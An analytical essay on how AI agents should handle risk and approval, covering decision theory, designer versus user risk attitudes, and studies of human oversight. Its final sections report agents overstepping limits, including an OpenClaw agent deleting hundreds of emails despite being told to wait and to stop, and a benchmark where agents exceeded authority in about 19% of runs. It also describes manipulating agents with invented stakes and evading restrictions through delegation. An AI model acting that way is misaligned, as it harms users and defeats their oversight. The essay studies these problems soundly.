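A user who knows that her agent can spend at most $4,000 can plan around that limit. If the agent may spend more whenever it thinks the benefit is large enough, she has to predict how it will reason, and anyone checking its conduct afterwards has to assess that reasoning. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but it accepts that rules make behavior more predictable and violations easier to identify.

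Fixed limits also make an agent harder to manipulate. Suppose a web page tells an agent that 1,000 people will die unless it sends $500 to a certain account. The agent is 99.9% sure that this is a lie. It still calculates that paying would save an average of one life (0.001 × 1,000), which is surely worth $500. If the agent becomes more sceptical, the scammer can claim that a million people will die. Anyone who invents large enough stakes can therefore manipulate an agent that acts on expected benefit.

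Under the chain of command, the page has no authority, so a moving story on it doesn't change the agent's budget. OpenAI's 2025 text lists claims that thousands will die among the arguments that shouldn't change how a model interprets its higher rules. An attacker can still look for gaps in a rule. For example, an agent that may not send money might ask another agent to send it. The 2026 Spec closes this gap by forbidding the model to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

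### The case for judgment

No one can write a rule for every situation, as OpenAI concedes in explaining its rewrite. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should default to doing nothing when root-level principles conflict. This is sensible if doing nothing is harmless, but at the clinic it means 50 more serious events per 1,000 patients, which the agent would have no way of taking into account.

Defenders of fixed limits can reply that the agent can alert someone instead of acting alone or staying silent. For example, it can tell the clinic about the new drug and let the doctors decide. This works when somebody reads the message in time, as would happen in most of the examples so far, but it fails for the traveller whose insurance lapses while she is in the air.

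Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from rules that don't serve anyone. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and this could affect its behaviour elsewhere. At the clinic, an agent trained to avoid blame might learn to leave every prescription alone. The worry is plausible, but it applies more to pointless rules than to rules whose purpose the developer can explain.

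### Mistakes that every copy makes

Defenders of fixed limits often point out that every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a mistake in one copy's judgment is likely to appear in all of them. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to be careful. But a bad rule also applies to every copy. If 1,000 clinics like the one in the example use agents that are not allowed to change drugs, the rule leads to 50,000 serious events that switching would have prevented.

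Scale affects the spread of possible results more than the average. Suppose those 1,000 agents are 80% sure of the figures for the new drug, with a 20% chance that it actually causes 100 bleeds per 1,000 patients each year instead of 10. In that case, switching would add 40 serious events at each clinic instead of preventing 50. Within about five weeks, or a tenth of a year, the results will show which is true, and all the clinics will then use the better drug.

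| During the first tenth of a year | If the figures are right (80%) | If they are wrong (20%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch at all 1,000 clinics | 5,000 events prevented | 4,000 extra events | 3,200 prevented |
| Switch at 10 clinics first | 50 events prevented | 40 extra events | 32 prevented |

Ten clinics are enough to show whether the figures are right, because they would see about 10 bleeds in that time if the figures were right and about 100 if they were wrong. Most people responsible for a health service would probably start with the ten. That choice would prevent over 3,000 fewer events on average, but it would avoid a one-in-five chance of causing 4,000. An agent that maximised expected benefit would switch everywhere at once.

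## Whose attitude to risk the agent should use

A health service that tries a new drug at ten clinics first gives up some expected benefit for a narrower range of results, which makes it risk-averse. People who agree on the facts and on how good each outcome would be can still differ in how risk-averse they are. An agent acting for them therefore has to use somebody's attitude to risk, and the people it affects may not share it.

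Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both would enjoy a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds would make the same choice for both, which one of them would not want.

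Expected utility theory can explain some caution. In an example from Thoma, someone prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If the first £100 would do more for her than the next £200, her choice maximises expected utility. On the usual reading, the theory rules out caution about value itself, which Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. Designers usually write down an agent's goals as a score and have it maximise the expected score. This also rules out pure risk aversion, and Thoma complains that designers seldom acknowledge that it does.

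### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that researchers have used to test theories of risk ever since. Both involve bets on which of 100 numbered tickets someone will draw. The first choice is between bets A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Bet | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
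| B | $1 million | Nothing | $5 million |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. But in each choice, both options have the same outcome on tickets 1–89, and on the other eleven tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

No set of utilities can produce the popular pattern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A means that 11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 10 times the utility of $5 million, and preferring D means that it is less.

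Defenders of the axiom conclude that most people are making a mistake, but the popular choices are easy to understand. Choosing bet B means risking a guaranteed fortune, whereas someone choosing between C and D will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, researchers have found the same pattern in people's economic and healthcare choices.

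### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to allow for people who choose this way. Her rule starts with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. The weight equals that chance for a risk-neutral person and is smaller for a cautious one. Buchak's working example squares the chance, so a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%.

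Clatterbuck and colleagues apply this to a coin toss in which the player gains 200 units of value on heads and loses 100 on tails. The player is certain to get at least −100 and has a 50% chance of getting 300 more.

- Risk-neutral: −100 + (0.5 × 300) = +50
- Cautious: −100 + (0.5² × 300) = −25

Refusing is worth 0, so the risk-neutral person plays and the cautious one doesn't. Squaring the chance of winning is equivalent to valuing the gamble as if the person had to play it twice and keep the worse result. The chance of winning both times is 25%, which gives the same −25.

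The rule can also produce the popular Allais choices. Suppose $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. If she squares the chances, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99, so she prefers A. C is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012 and D is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so she prefers D.

Under this rule, someone who refuses to risk 100 for a gain of 200 will also refuse to risk 1 for a gain of 2. Many people would be more willing to take the smaller bet. In 2023, Bottomley and Williamson proposed an alternative that attaches the extra weight to the size of the outcome instead of its probability, so that a person can be nearly risk-neutral about small sums and very cautious about her life savings. An agent that handles both restaurant bookings and pensions would need a rule like this.

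In the original clinic example, the patient's attitude to risk doesn't matter. Each drug leaves her either well or with a serious event, and all serious events are equally bad, so everybody should prefer the drug with the smaller chance of one. Attitudes start to matter when there are at least three levels of outcome, such as winning, losing and staying put. Even then the effect may be small. If we change the example so that a bleed is worse than a stroke, a risk-neutral patient should refuse the new drug once she considers a bleed more than 6 times as bad, and a patient who squares her chances should refuse it at about 5.6 times. These thresholds are close because both drugs carry only small risks, and squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small risk.

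### One gamble or a thousand

An agent that makes decisions for people needs to know which people it is standing in for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might be a proxy for a low-level agent, meaning its user or the kind of person who used to make the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as the designer or regulator who controls how thousands of copies behave. A user faces the coin toss once, but a designer who decides whether agents should accept it is deciding about all the tosses together.

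The table shows what happens when someone who squares her chances considers several independent tosses as a single package.

| Number of tosses | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value to the cautious person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +50 | 50% | −25 |
| 2 | +100 | 25% | −12.5 |
| 3 | +150 | 12.5% | +9.4 |
| 1,000 | +50,000 | Practically zero | About +47,300 |

She refuses one toss or two but accepts a package of three. With 1,000 tosses, the total will usually be between 40,000 and 60,000, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in a trillion trillion. A cautious designer and a risk-neutral one would both tell the agents to play.

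Thoma makes the same point with a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first accident, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent cases, always choosing the first saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. She argues that the safe policy looks unreasonably cautious at that scale.

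How many cases this takes depends on how good the gamble is. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, taking the gamble every time has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy would. It would take roughly 27,000 cases to bring that chance down to 1%. So a designer can't defend a slightly favourable gamble just by pointing out that her company has many customers.

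People commonly refuse a single gamble but accept a large package of them, though this is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma points out that nobody in her cases need be inconsistent, because the user faces only the single gamble and the designer only the package. Both can be reasonable and still want the agent to do different things.

### Who keeps the winnings

If the 1,000 tosses belong to 1,000 different people, about 500 of them lose 100 each. None of them receives the total of +50,000, which is the sum of their separate results. A cautious user who has just lost 100 gets nothing from a stranger's gain of 200, so the argument that persuades the designer gives her no reason to want the toss.

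It would give her a reason if all 1,000 tosses were hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but more would accept 100 such tosses, which together are worth $12,500 on average and have about a 7% chance of an overall loss. An AI agent can make far more decisions for one person than she would have made herself, so some of her gambles will average out within her own life. If it books 200 cheap train tickets a year for her, it can sensibly accept a small chance of losing the fare on each one, but it can't treat her only hip operation this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that where agents let people attempt important choices many more times, traditionally cautious people may start to behave more like expected utility maximisers, and those who don't may be left behind.

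The affected person may be neither the user nor the designer. In the rescue case, the coordinator used to make the decision, but the victims bear the risk. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second, and a member of the public is equally likely to be any of the four. Her chance of rescue is 25% under a policy of choosing the first accident and 37.5% under a policy of choosing the second. She will be either rescued or not, so she should prefer the second policy however cautious she is. The coordinator's caution therefore doesn't reflect any caution among the public, which is a good reason for a rescue agent to be risk-neutral about lives even if the coordinator was not.

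In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing would kill 200. The driver is safe either way, so here too the person being cautious isn't the one at risk.

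Thoma doesn't choose one perspective for every case, because both have drawbacks. If agents follow their users' attitudes, the results will almost certainly be worse overall than necessary, and regulators will have to accept that. If agents follow the designer's perspective, companies and governments will control decisions that people used to make for themselves. Users will have to live with choices they would never have made, and they may feel responsible for them, since they decided to use the agent and may have watched an accident happen.

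Thoma also thinks this makes it harder to share responsibility between the designer and the driver. It seems unfair to blame a designer for the extra deaths caused by cautious cars if the cars were meant to reflect their drivers' attitudes to risk, or to blame a driver for a gamble that makes sense only across 100,000 cars.

Users would sometimes agree to the designer's policy once they understood it. If every self-driving car favoured its own passengers, everybody might be worse off than if all the cars were more considerate, so each driver has a reason to accept a common rule. The coin tosses give a user no such reason, because they are independent and her odds don't improve when other people's agents also play. If she agreed, she would be taking a gamble she dislikes to increase the total gain across all users, which she doesn't share.

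### When every copy makes the same mistake

The designer's confidence depends on the tosses being independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents believe the chance of winning is 50%, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 20%. If it is 20%, each toss would lose 40 on average.

| How the agents go wrong | Average total | Chance of an overall loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent has its own separate 10% chance of being mistaken | +41,000 | Practically zero |
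| All the agents are mistaken together or not at all | +41,000 | 10% |

In the first row, about 100 agents are mistaken and the other 900 make up for their losses. In the second, there is a 90% chance of winning about 50,000 and a 10% chance of losing about 40,000. With a million agents, the chance of an overall loss is still 10%, but the loss is about 40 million.

A designer would struggle to notice this by comparing agents in pairs, because the correlation between any two results is only about 0.03, where 1 means they always match. Yet that correlation makes the spread of the total nearly six times as wide.

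A shared mistake also makes it matter again how cautious the designer is, because it turns 1,000 small gambles that average out into one large gamble on whether the model is right. Suppose she is only 60% sure that it is. The average total is still positive, at 14,000, but if she squares her chances, the policy is worth −40,000 + (0.6² × 90,000) = −7,600 and she should refuse it. So the argument that designers should be risk-neutral applies only to the part of the risk that differs from case to case.

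Outside events can have the same effect even when the model has made no mistake. An agent that moves thousands of people's savings into shares can't count on some people's gains to offset others' losses, because a crash would hit nearly all of them at once.

Clatterbuck and colleagues expect a few companies and models to dominate the market for agents, at least at first, so a handful of systems may in effect make decisions that used to be spread across millions of people. They add that fast, numerous and often correlated automated systems have already disrupted markets unpredictably, as in the flash crashes that occur where high-frequency trading dominates.

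### A thousand people sending the same message

Anthropic asks its models to think about many cases at once, though for a different purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending it the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them. It describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

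In one example, 1,000 users ask which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few might want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or trying to stay safe. The information is easy to find, so Claude should probably say which chemicals not to mix. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them, because they are so dangerous. Other tasks are fine even if most users mean harm, because they could do little harm with Claude's help.

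This exercise puts Claude in the position of Thoma's high-level agent, except that the 1,000 users have different intentions, while the 1,000 people tossing coins differ only in their luck. The exercise also starts from the fact that one policy will apply to everyone who sends the message, so it doesn't require their cases to be independent. A badly chosen policy is wrong for all of them together.

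The exercise could also cover attitudes to risk. Imagine that 1,000 people ask an agent to put their savings somewhere sensible. Some will retire next year, some have forty years to wait, and some would be very anxious about a 10% fall. No single fund suits them all. If the agent has to answer without knowing more, it can look for the answer that does best across the group. But it can usually ask a question or two first, and each answer narrows the group it has to consider. An agent that has looked after someone's money for years should think mainly about that person rather than everyone who might make the same request.

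Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, or to start a risky personal venture, although it may express concern. Together the two passages suggest, reasonably, that the agent should think in terms of policies when its answer could help someone to hurt other people, and defer to the user when the risk is hers and she has chosen it. Neither passage covers cases where the agent chooses a risk for a user who hasn't said how cautious she is.

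### The agent as proxy and the agent as tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of setting an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent represents its user, as a public relations representative or the executor of an estate does, and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results. Its developer fixes or at least limits its attitude to risk, and the user chooses from the options offered.

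Whether to treat the agent as a tool or a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious woman's financial adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a bet that could lose them all, and it pays off, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If her caution was only a strategy for having enough money, she has lost nothing she valued, which fits treating the agent as a tool. If she also cares about not having her savings gambled with, she has lost something even though the bet succeeded, and a proxy is the better fit.

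Investment funds show how a menu can work. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the brokerage Charles Schwab that compares model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. In the conservative one, with 30% in shares, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, and the largest loss along the way would have been 14%. In the aggressive one, with 80% in shares, it would have grown to about $892,000, with a largest loss of 44%. A saver can understand that choice without knowing any decision theory. The menu leaves out the extremes of holding only shares or only bonds.

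They suggest that developers publish similar records for agents. A travel agent's record could include the percentage of flights missed and the average time its users spent waiting in airports. Someone who hates airports could then choose a bolder agent, knowing roughly how often she would miss a flight.

Many arrangements fall between a pure proxy and a single fixed tool. A developer could copy each user's attitude to risk unless it is reckless. It could start every agent at the same default and let it move part of the way towards its user's attitude. Or it could make an agent more cautious with large sums than with dinner reservations.

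On balance, Clatterbuck and colleagues think the tool model has considerable strengths. A developer that copied every user's attitude to risk would sometimes build reckless agents, and would share the blame for what they did. Human professionals don't copy their clients' attitudes to risk either. A doctor doesn't have to order every possible test for a very anxious patient, and a financial adviser isn't obliged to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency, even if the adviser can't stop him.

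The tool model seems less attractive when the user has no good way to compare agents and choose one. A patient doesn't choose the clinic's agent, and she may not know that it has an attitude to risk. If she can say how much risk she would accept, the clinic has little excuse for using the developer's attitude instead of hers.

### Measuring how cautious someone is

A proxy agent would need to measure its user's attitude to risk, which is harder than it sounds. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer option that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both options had a 10% chance of the higher payment in the first choice, and this chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last.

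A risk-neutral person picks the safer option in the first four choices and then switches, because the riskier option pays more on average from the fifth choice onwards. Someone who waits until the seventh choice to switch gives up about 51 cents on average at the sixth in return for a more predictable payment. Across the versions of the experiment, 56 to 81% of people were risk-averse, 13 to 29% were risk-neutral and 6 to 15% preferred risk.

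Real stakes can make people more cautious. In a study published in 1980, Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India gambles with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more cautious as the prizes grew. An agent that measured its user's attitude to risk with small imaginary bets could therefore take too much risk with her savings.

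People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to an epidemic that was expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An agent could therefore get either answer from many of its users by choosing its words, and it isn't obvious which answer reflects the user's real attitude.

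The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. She may be cautious about each investment but also want to be sure of a comfortable retirement. If she always picks the safest fund, she will probably have much less to retire on. An agent that learned only from her approval of individual investments would keep choosing safe ones and leave her worse off by her own standards.

For these reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with a rough match, in which the user describes how cautious she is in general and the developer gives her one of a few types of agent. They report that such descriptions are more reliable than choices between lotteries. The agent can then adjust to the choices it sees her make, but it should apply what it learns in one area of her life only to that area. If she keeps choosing short connections between flights, it should learn to book them without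 concluding that she would also like a riskier surgery.

They also suggest that the agent check with her after something goes badly. It could tell her that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that one. This is better than asking her to rate the outcome, because how a gamble turns out doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible.

### When nobody knows the person's attitude

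Sometimes we don't know a person's attitude to risk, as with an unconscious patient or a new user who hasn't been asked yet. Buchak proposes that we then choose as if the person had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a rule she calls the Risk Principle. Under the same rule, when we choose for a group, we should follow the most cautious of its reasonable members. Thoma calls a similar rule attractive for a designer who doesn't know her users' attitudes, because we should err on the side of caution with other people's lives.

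Buchak supports the principle with an example about a carpool. A driver discovers that her car's back seatbelts are broken. She would need every passenger's permission to drive without fixing the seatbelts, but she wouldn't need anyone's permission to stop and fix them, even though this would make everyone late. This is so even if it turns out that all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

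Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the example proves much, because it includes the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain. A client whose adviser is too cautious has a smaller chance of becoming rich, and future income is worth having for the same reasons as money already in the bank. Anyone who assumes that losses matter much more than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the principle can't justify caution to someone who isn't. They conclude that a developer's choice of default will depend partly on the developer's own attitude to risk.

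A rough calculation shows how demanding Buchak's principle is. Suppose an agent must accept or refuse the coin toss for each of its users, knowing nothing about them. Some are risk-neutral and value the toss at +50, and the others square the chance of winning and value it at −25. Accepting leaves each cautious user 25 worse off by her own reckoning, and refusing leaves each risk-neutral user 50 worse off. By the same reasoning as the treatment threshold, accepting is better on average if more than 25/(25 + 50), or one third, of the users are risk-neutral. Under Buchak's principle, the agent should refuse even if only one user in a thousand were cautious.

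The calculation assumes that one person's 25 can be weighed against another's 50, which Buchak could reject. It also depends on how many users are cautious. In Holt and Laury's experiments, between 19 and 44% of people were risk-neutral or preferred risk, a range that includes the one-third mark, and some of the risk-averse people would also have accepted this toss.

The seatbelt example is persuasive mainly because being late is minor and a crash without seatbelts could be fatal. Even a risk-neutral driver would probably stop. When the possible loss is much worse than the missed gain, a cautious default gives up little and protects the people who would mind the risk most. But the agent has no strong reason to assume that a stranger is unusually cautious if the loss and the gain are similar in size.

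A cautious default can also mean acting. If the clinic's patients were all unconscious, the most cautious reasonable attitude would still favour switching them to the new drug, because leaving them on the old one would expose them to the larger risk.

The developer must also specify which outcome the agent should be cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose user is very averse to being late. The car calculates that going 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time, so it drives that fast.

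## Whether asking for approval protects people

If the car had asked first, its user would probably have said she would rather be late than speed. Asking can help an agent find out what someone wants, but questions take up people's time, people often approve things they haven't read, and some agents go ahead without asking.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that an action suits the person it works for. She gains 10 if it does and loses 50 if it doesn't. Acting without asking is worth

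(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4.

If the agent asks and she always answers correctly, it goes ahead only when the action suits her. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the time and annoyance of answering. It is better than acting without asking if that burden is less than 5, the expected loss that her answer prevents.

If she catches only a fifth of the bad actions, 8% of all actions still go ahead and hurt her. Asking is then worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.08 × 50) = 5 before subtracting the burden of asking, so it beats acting without asking only if that burden is less than 1. She may also refuse actions that would have suited her. If she refuses more than a ninth of the good actions while catching a fifth of the bad ones, she would be better off if the agent never asked, even if asking were no burden.

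The value of asking also depends on how sure the agent is. In the last two rows of this table, the agent's best alternative to asking is doing nothing, which is worth 0.

| Chance that the action suits her | Value of acting unasked | Asking pays if it costs less than (she is always right) | Asking pays if it costs less than (she catches a fifth of bad actions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
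| 90% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | −20 | 5 | Never pays |

The bottom right-hand cell is the worrying one. An agent that is only 50% sure that an action suits someone should leave it alone. If it instead asks a careless person and treats her "yes" as settling the matter, the expected result is −15. Her approval raises the chance that the action suits her to only about 56%, and acting is worthwhile only above 83%.

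*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a senior one. After finishing its work, the junior agent should hand the task over if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the senior agent is right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the loss from an error. If the loss is 50 and the penalty is 1, a junior agent that is 90% confident should hand over to a senior agent that is right 95% of the time, but not to one that is right 80% of the time.

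These calculations leave out a person's right to decide. If a patient has the final say over her own body, the clinic's agent must ask her before changing her drug, even if the developer can show that patients often decide badly. The calculations are a better guide to decisions that people are happy to delegate, such as which emails to archive.

### Questions compete for attention

An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on one busy person for answers. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. It can search old records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

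Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain it, and a search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 17% chance, and after three failures, the next has a 6% chance.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can do that work while the manager answers. They also show that agents can't coordinate perfectly if each considers only its own task, since one agent's question may delay a more urgent question from another. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents cut the combined cost of delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules.

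Their model assumes that the human always answers correctly. Evidence from medicine and software suggests that this is far too optimistic.

### What people understand when they consent

Researchers have studied the problem for decades in clinical trials, where the law requires careful explanation. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52% understood that chance would determine which treatment they received. While 67% understood the risks and side effects, only 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over 30 years.

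Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients dread a bleed so much that they should refuse the new drug. If 67 of them understand the risk and refuse, the other 33 will accept a drug that is bad for them by their own standards. That is still much better than not asking, when all 100 would get it. The clinic might also do better than the trials, because its patients don't have to understand placebos or randomisation.

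### Clicking "yes"

People who supervise AI agents seem to catch few problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users to approve its commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe and a careful user would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

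A better test is to plant a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each tester's session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

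With the figures from the 90% example, a question is worth up to 0.85 if the person catches 17% of bad actions, and up to 0.25 if they catch 5%. If the requests themselves wear people out, a needless question takes time to answer and also makes the person less likely to catch the next mistake.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with an automated check called auto mode, which lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. In the same test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

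Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A check that blocked everything would also catch every dangerous command, so catching 89% of them is useful only if most safe commands get through. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because flagged sessions aren't typical and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be sensible despite the test results, since people probably read more carefully when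 they know a decision matters.

### When a "yes" isn't a mistake

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40% of those seven, though approving something the agent wasn't asked to do can be reasonable.

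Some of these approvals are easy to defend. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of this group said yes. Someone who approves that call has given the assistant more authority than it had before. The approvals from the 35% who let it read private messages are harder to defend, though some of those people may have been happy for it to do so. Anthropic's test is better evidence of inattention, because hardly anybody who had read one of its planted commands would want that command to run.

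Yan had a second group set rules before the day began. Each person decided whether the assistant could do each of four things freely, only after asking or never: spend money, send or publish information, delete things and access private information. They required it to ask in 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67%. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

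Part of the gap could arise because the assistant never asked people about actions they had already banned, but that can't explain all of it. Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 received a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate is 54%, compared with 32% among people who decided on each action individually. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that any request reaching them was probably fine. Yan's study can't establish this, and not everyone was assigned to a group at random, because Yan recruited extra people for the group that set rules.

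### Approving a plan

An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking about the whole task at once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows the user what it intends to do before it starts. She can edit or approve the plan and can still interrupt the work later.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. A rejection may mean only that the user prefers a different approach, but it suggests that she read the plan. People can also judge "archive all promotional emails older than six months" more easily than the code that would do it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they do some of their oversight before the agent starts, by setting limits and planning the work with it.

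An agent often doesn't know what to ask until it has begun the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks in which some essential information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that drafted its plan before exploring would therefore leave most of the important questions unasked. Patients in Utah's acne pilot consent at a similarly early stage.

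An agent could explore first without changing anything, then present its plan. It would still need to check with the user again if it later found something that would have affected their decision.

### The inbox that OpenClaw deleted

Asking for approval doesn't protect people if the agent doesn't wait for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026), but the agent started deleting anyway.

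Yue told the OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her emails, but it kept going. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. Her real inbox was much larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text. This probably removed her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and that she didn't know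 whether she had missed something.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This seems inconsistent with the idea that the instruction had disappeared, but a model's account of why it did something is weak evidence of the real cause.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Testing an agent on something small first is normally good practice, but here the small test couldn't reveal a fault that appeared only with a large inbox. Letting the agent read emails but not delete them would have been safer, because that limit would have held no matter what the model remembered.

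### How often agents exceed their authority

Yue's experience is a single case. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents overstep. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task, they specified the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed what the user had authorized.

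In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. During a test run, the agent found the right fix, but it also posted the user's sensitive code to the forum from her account. A test that checked only whether the agent solved the problem would have counted this as a success.

The agents could always complete their tasks without overstepping, but the software didn't prevent them from overstepping. They could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any proposal that went too far. The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

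The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% with high effort and 19.3% with low).

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of similar tasks:

- Ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted by an attacker did (23.5% against 17.6%).
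- Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. This difference could be due to chance.

So protecting agents from attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved. Users also cannot rely on an agent to be much more careful when an action is dangerous.

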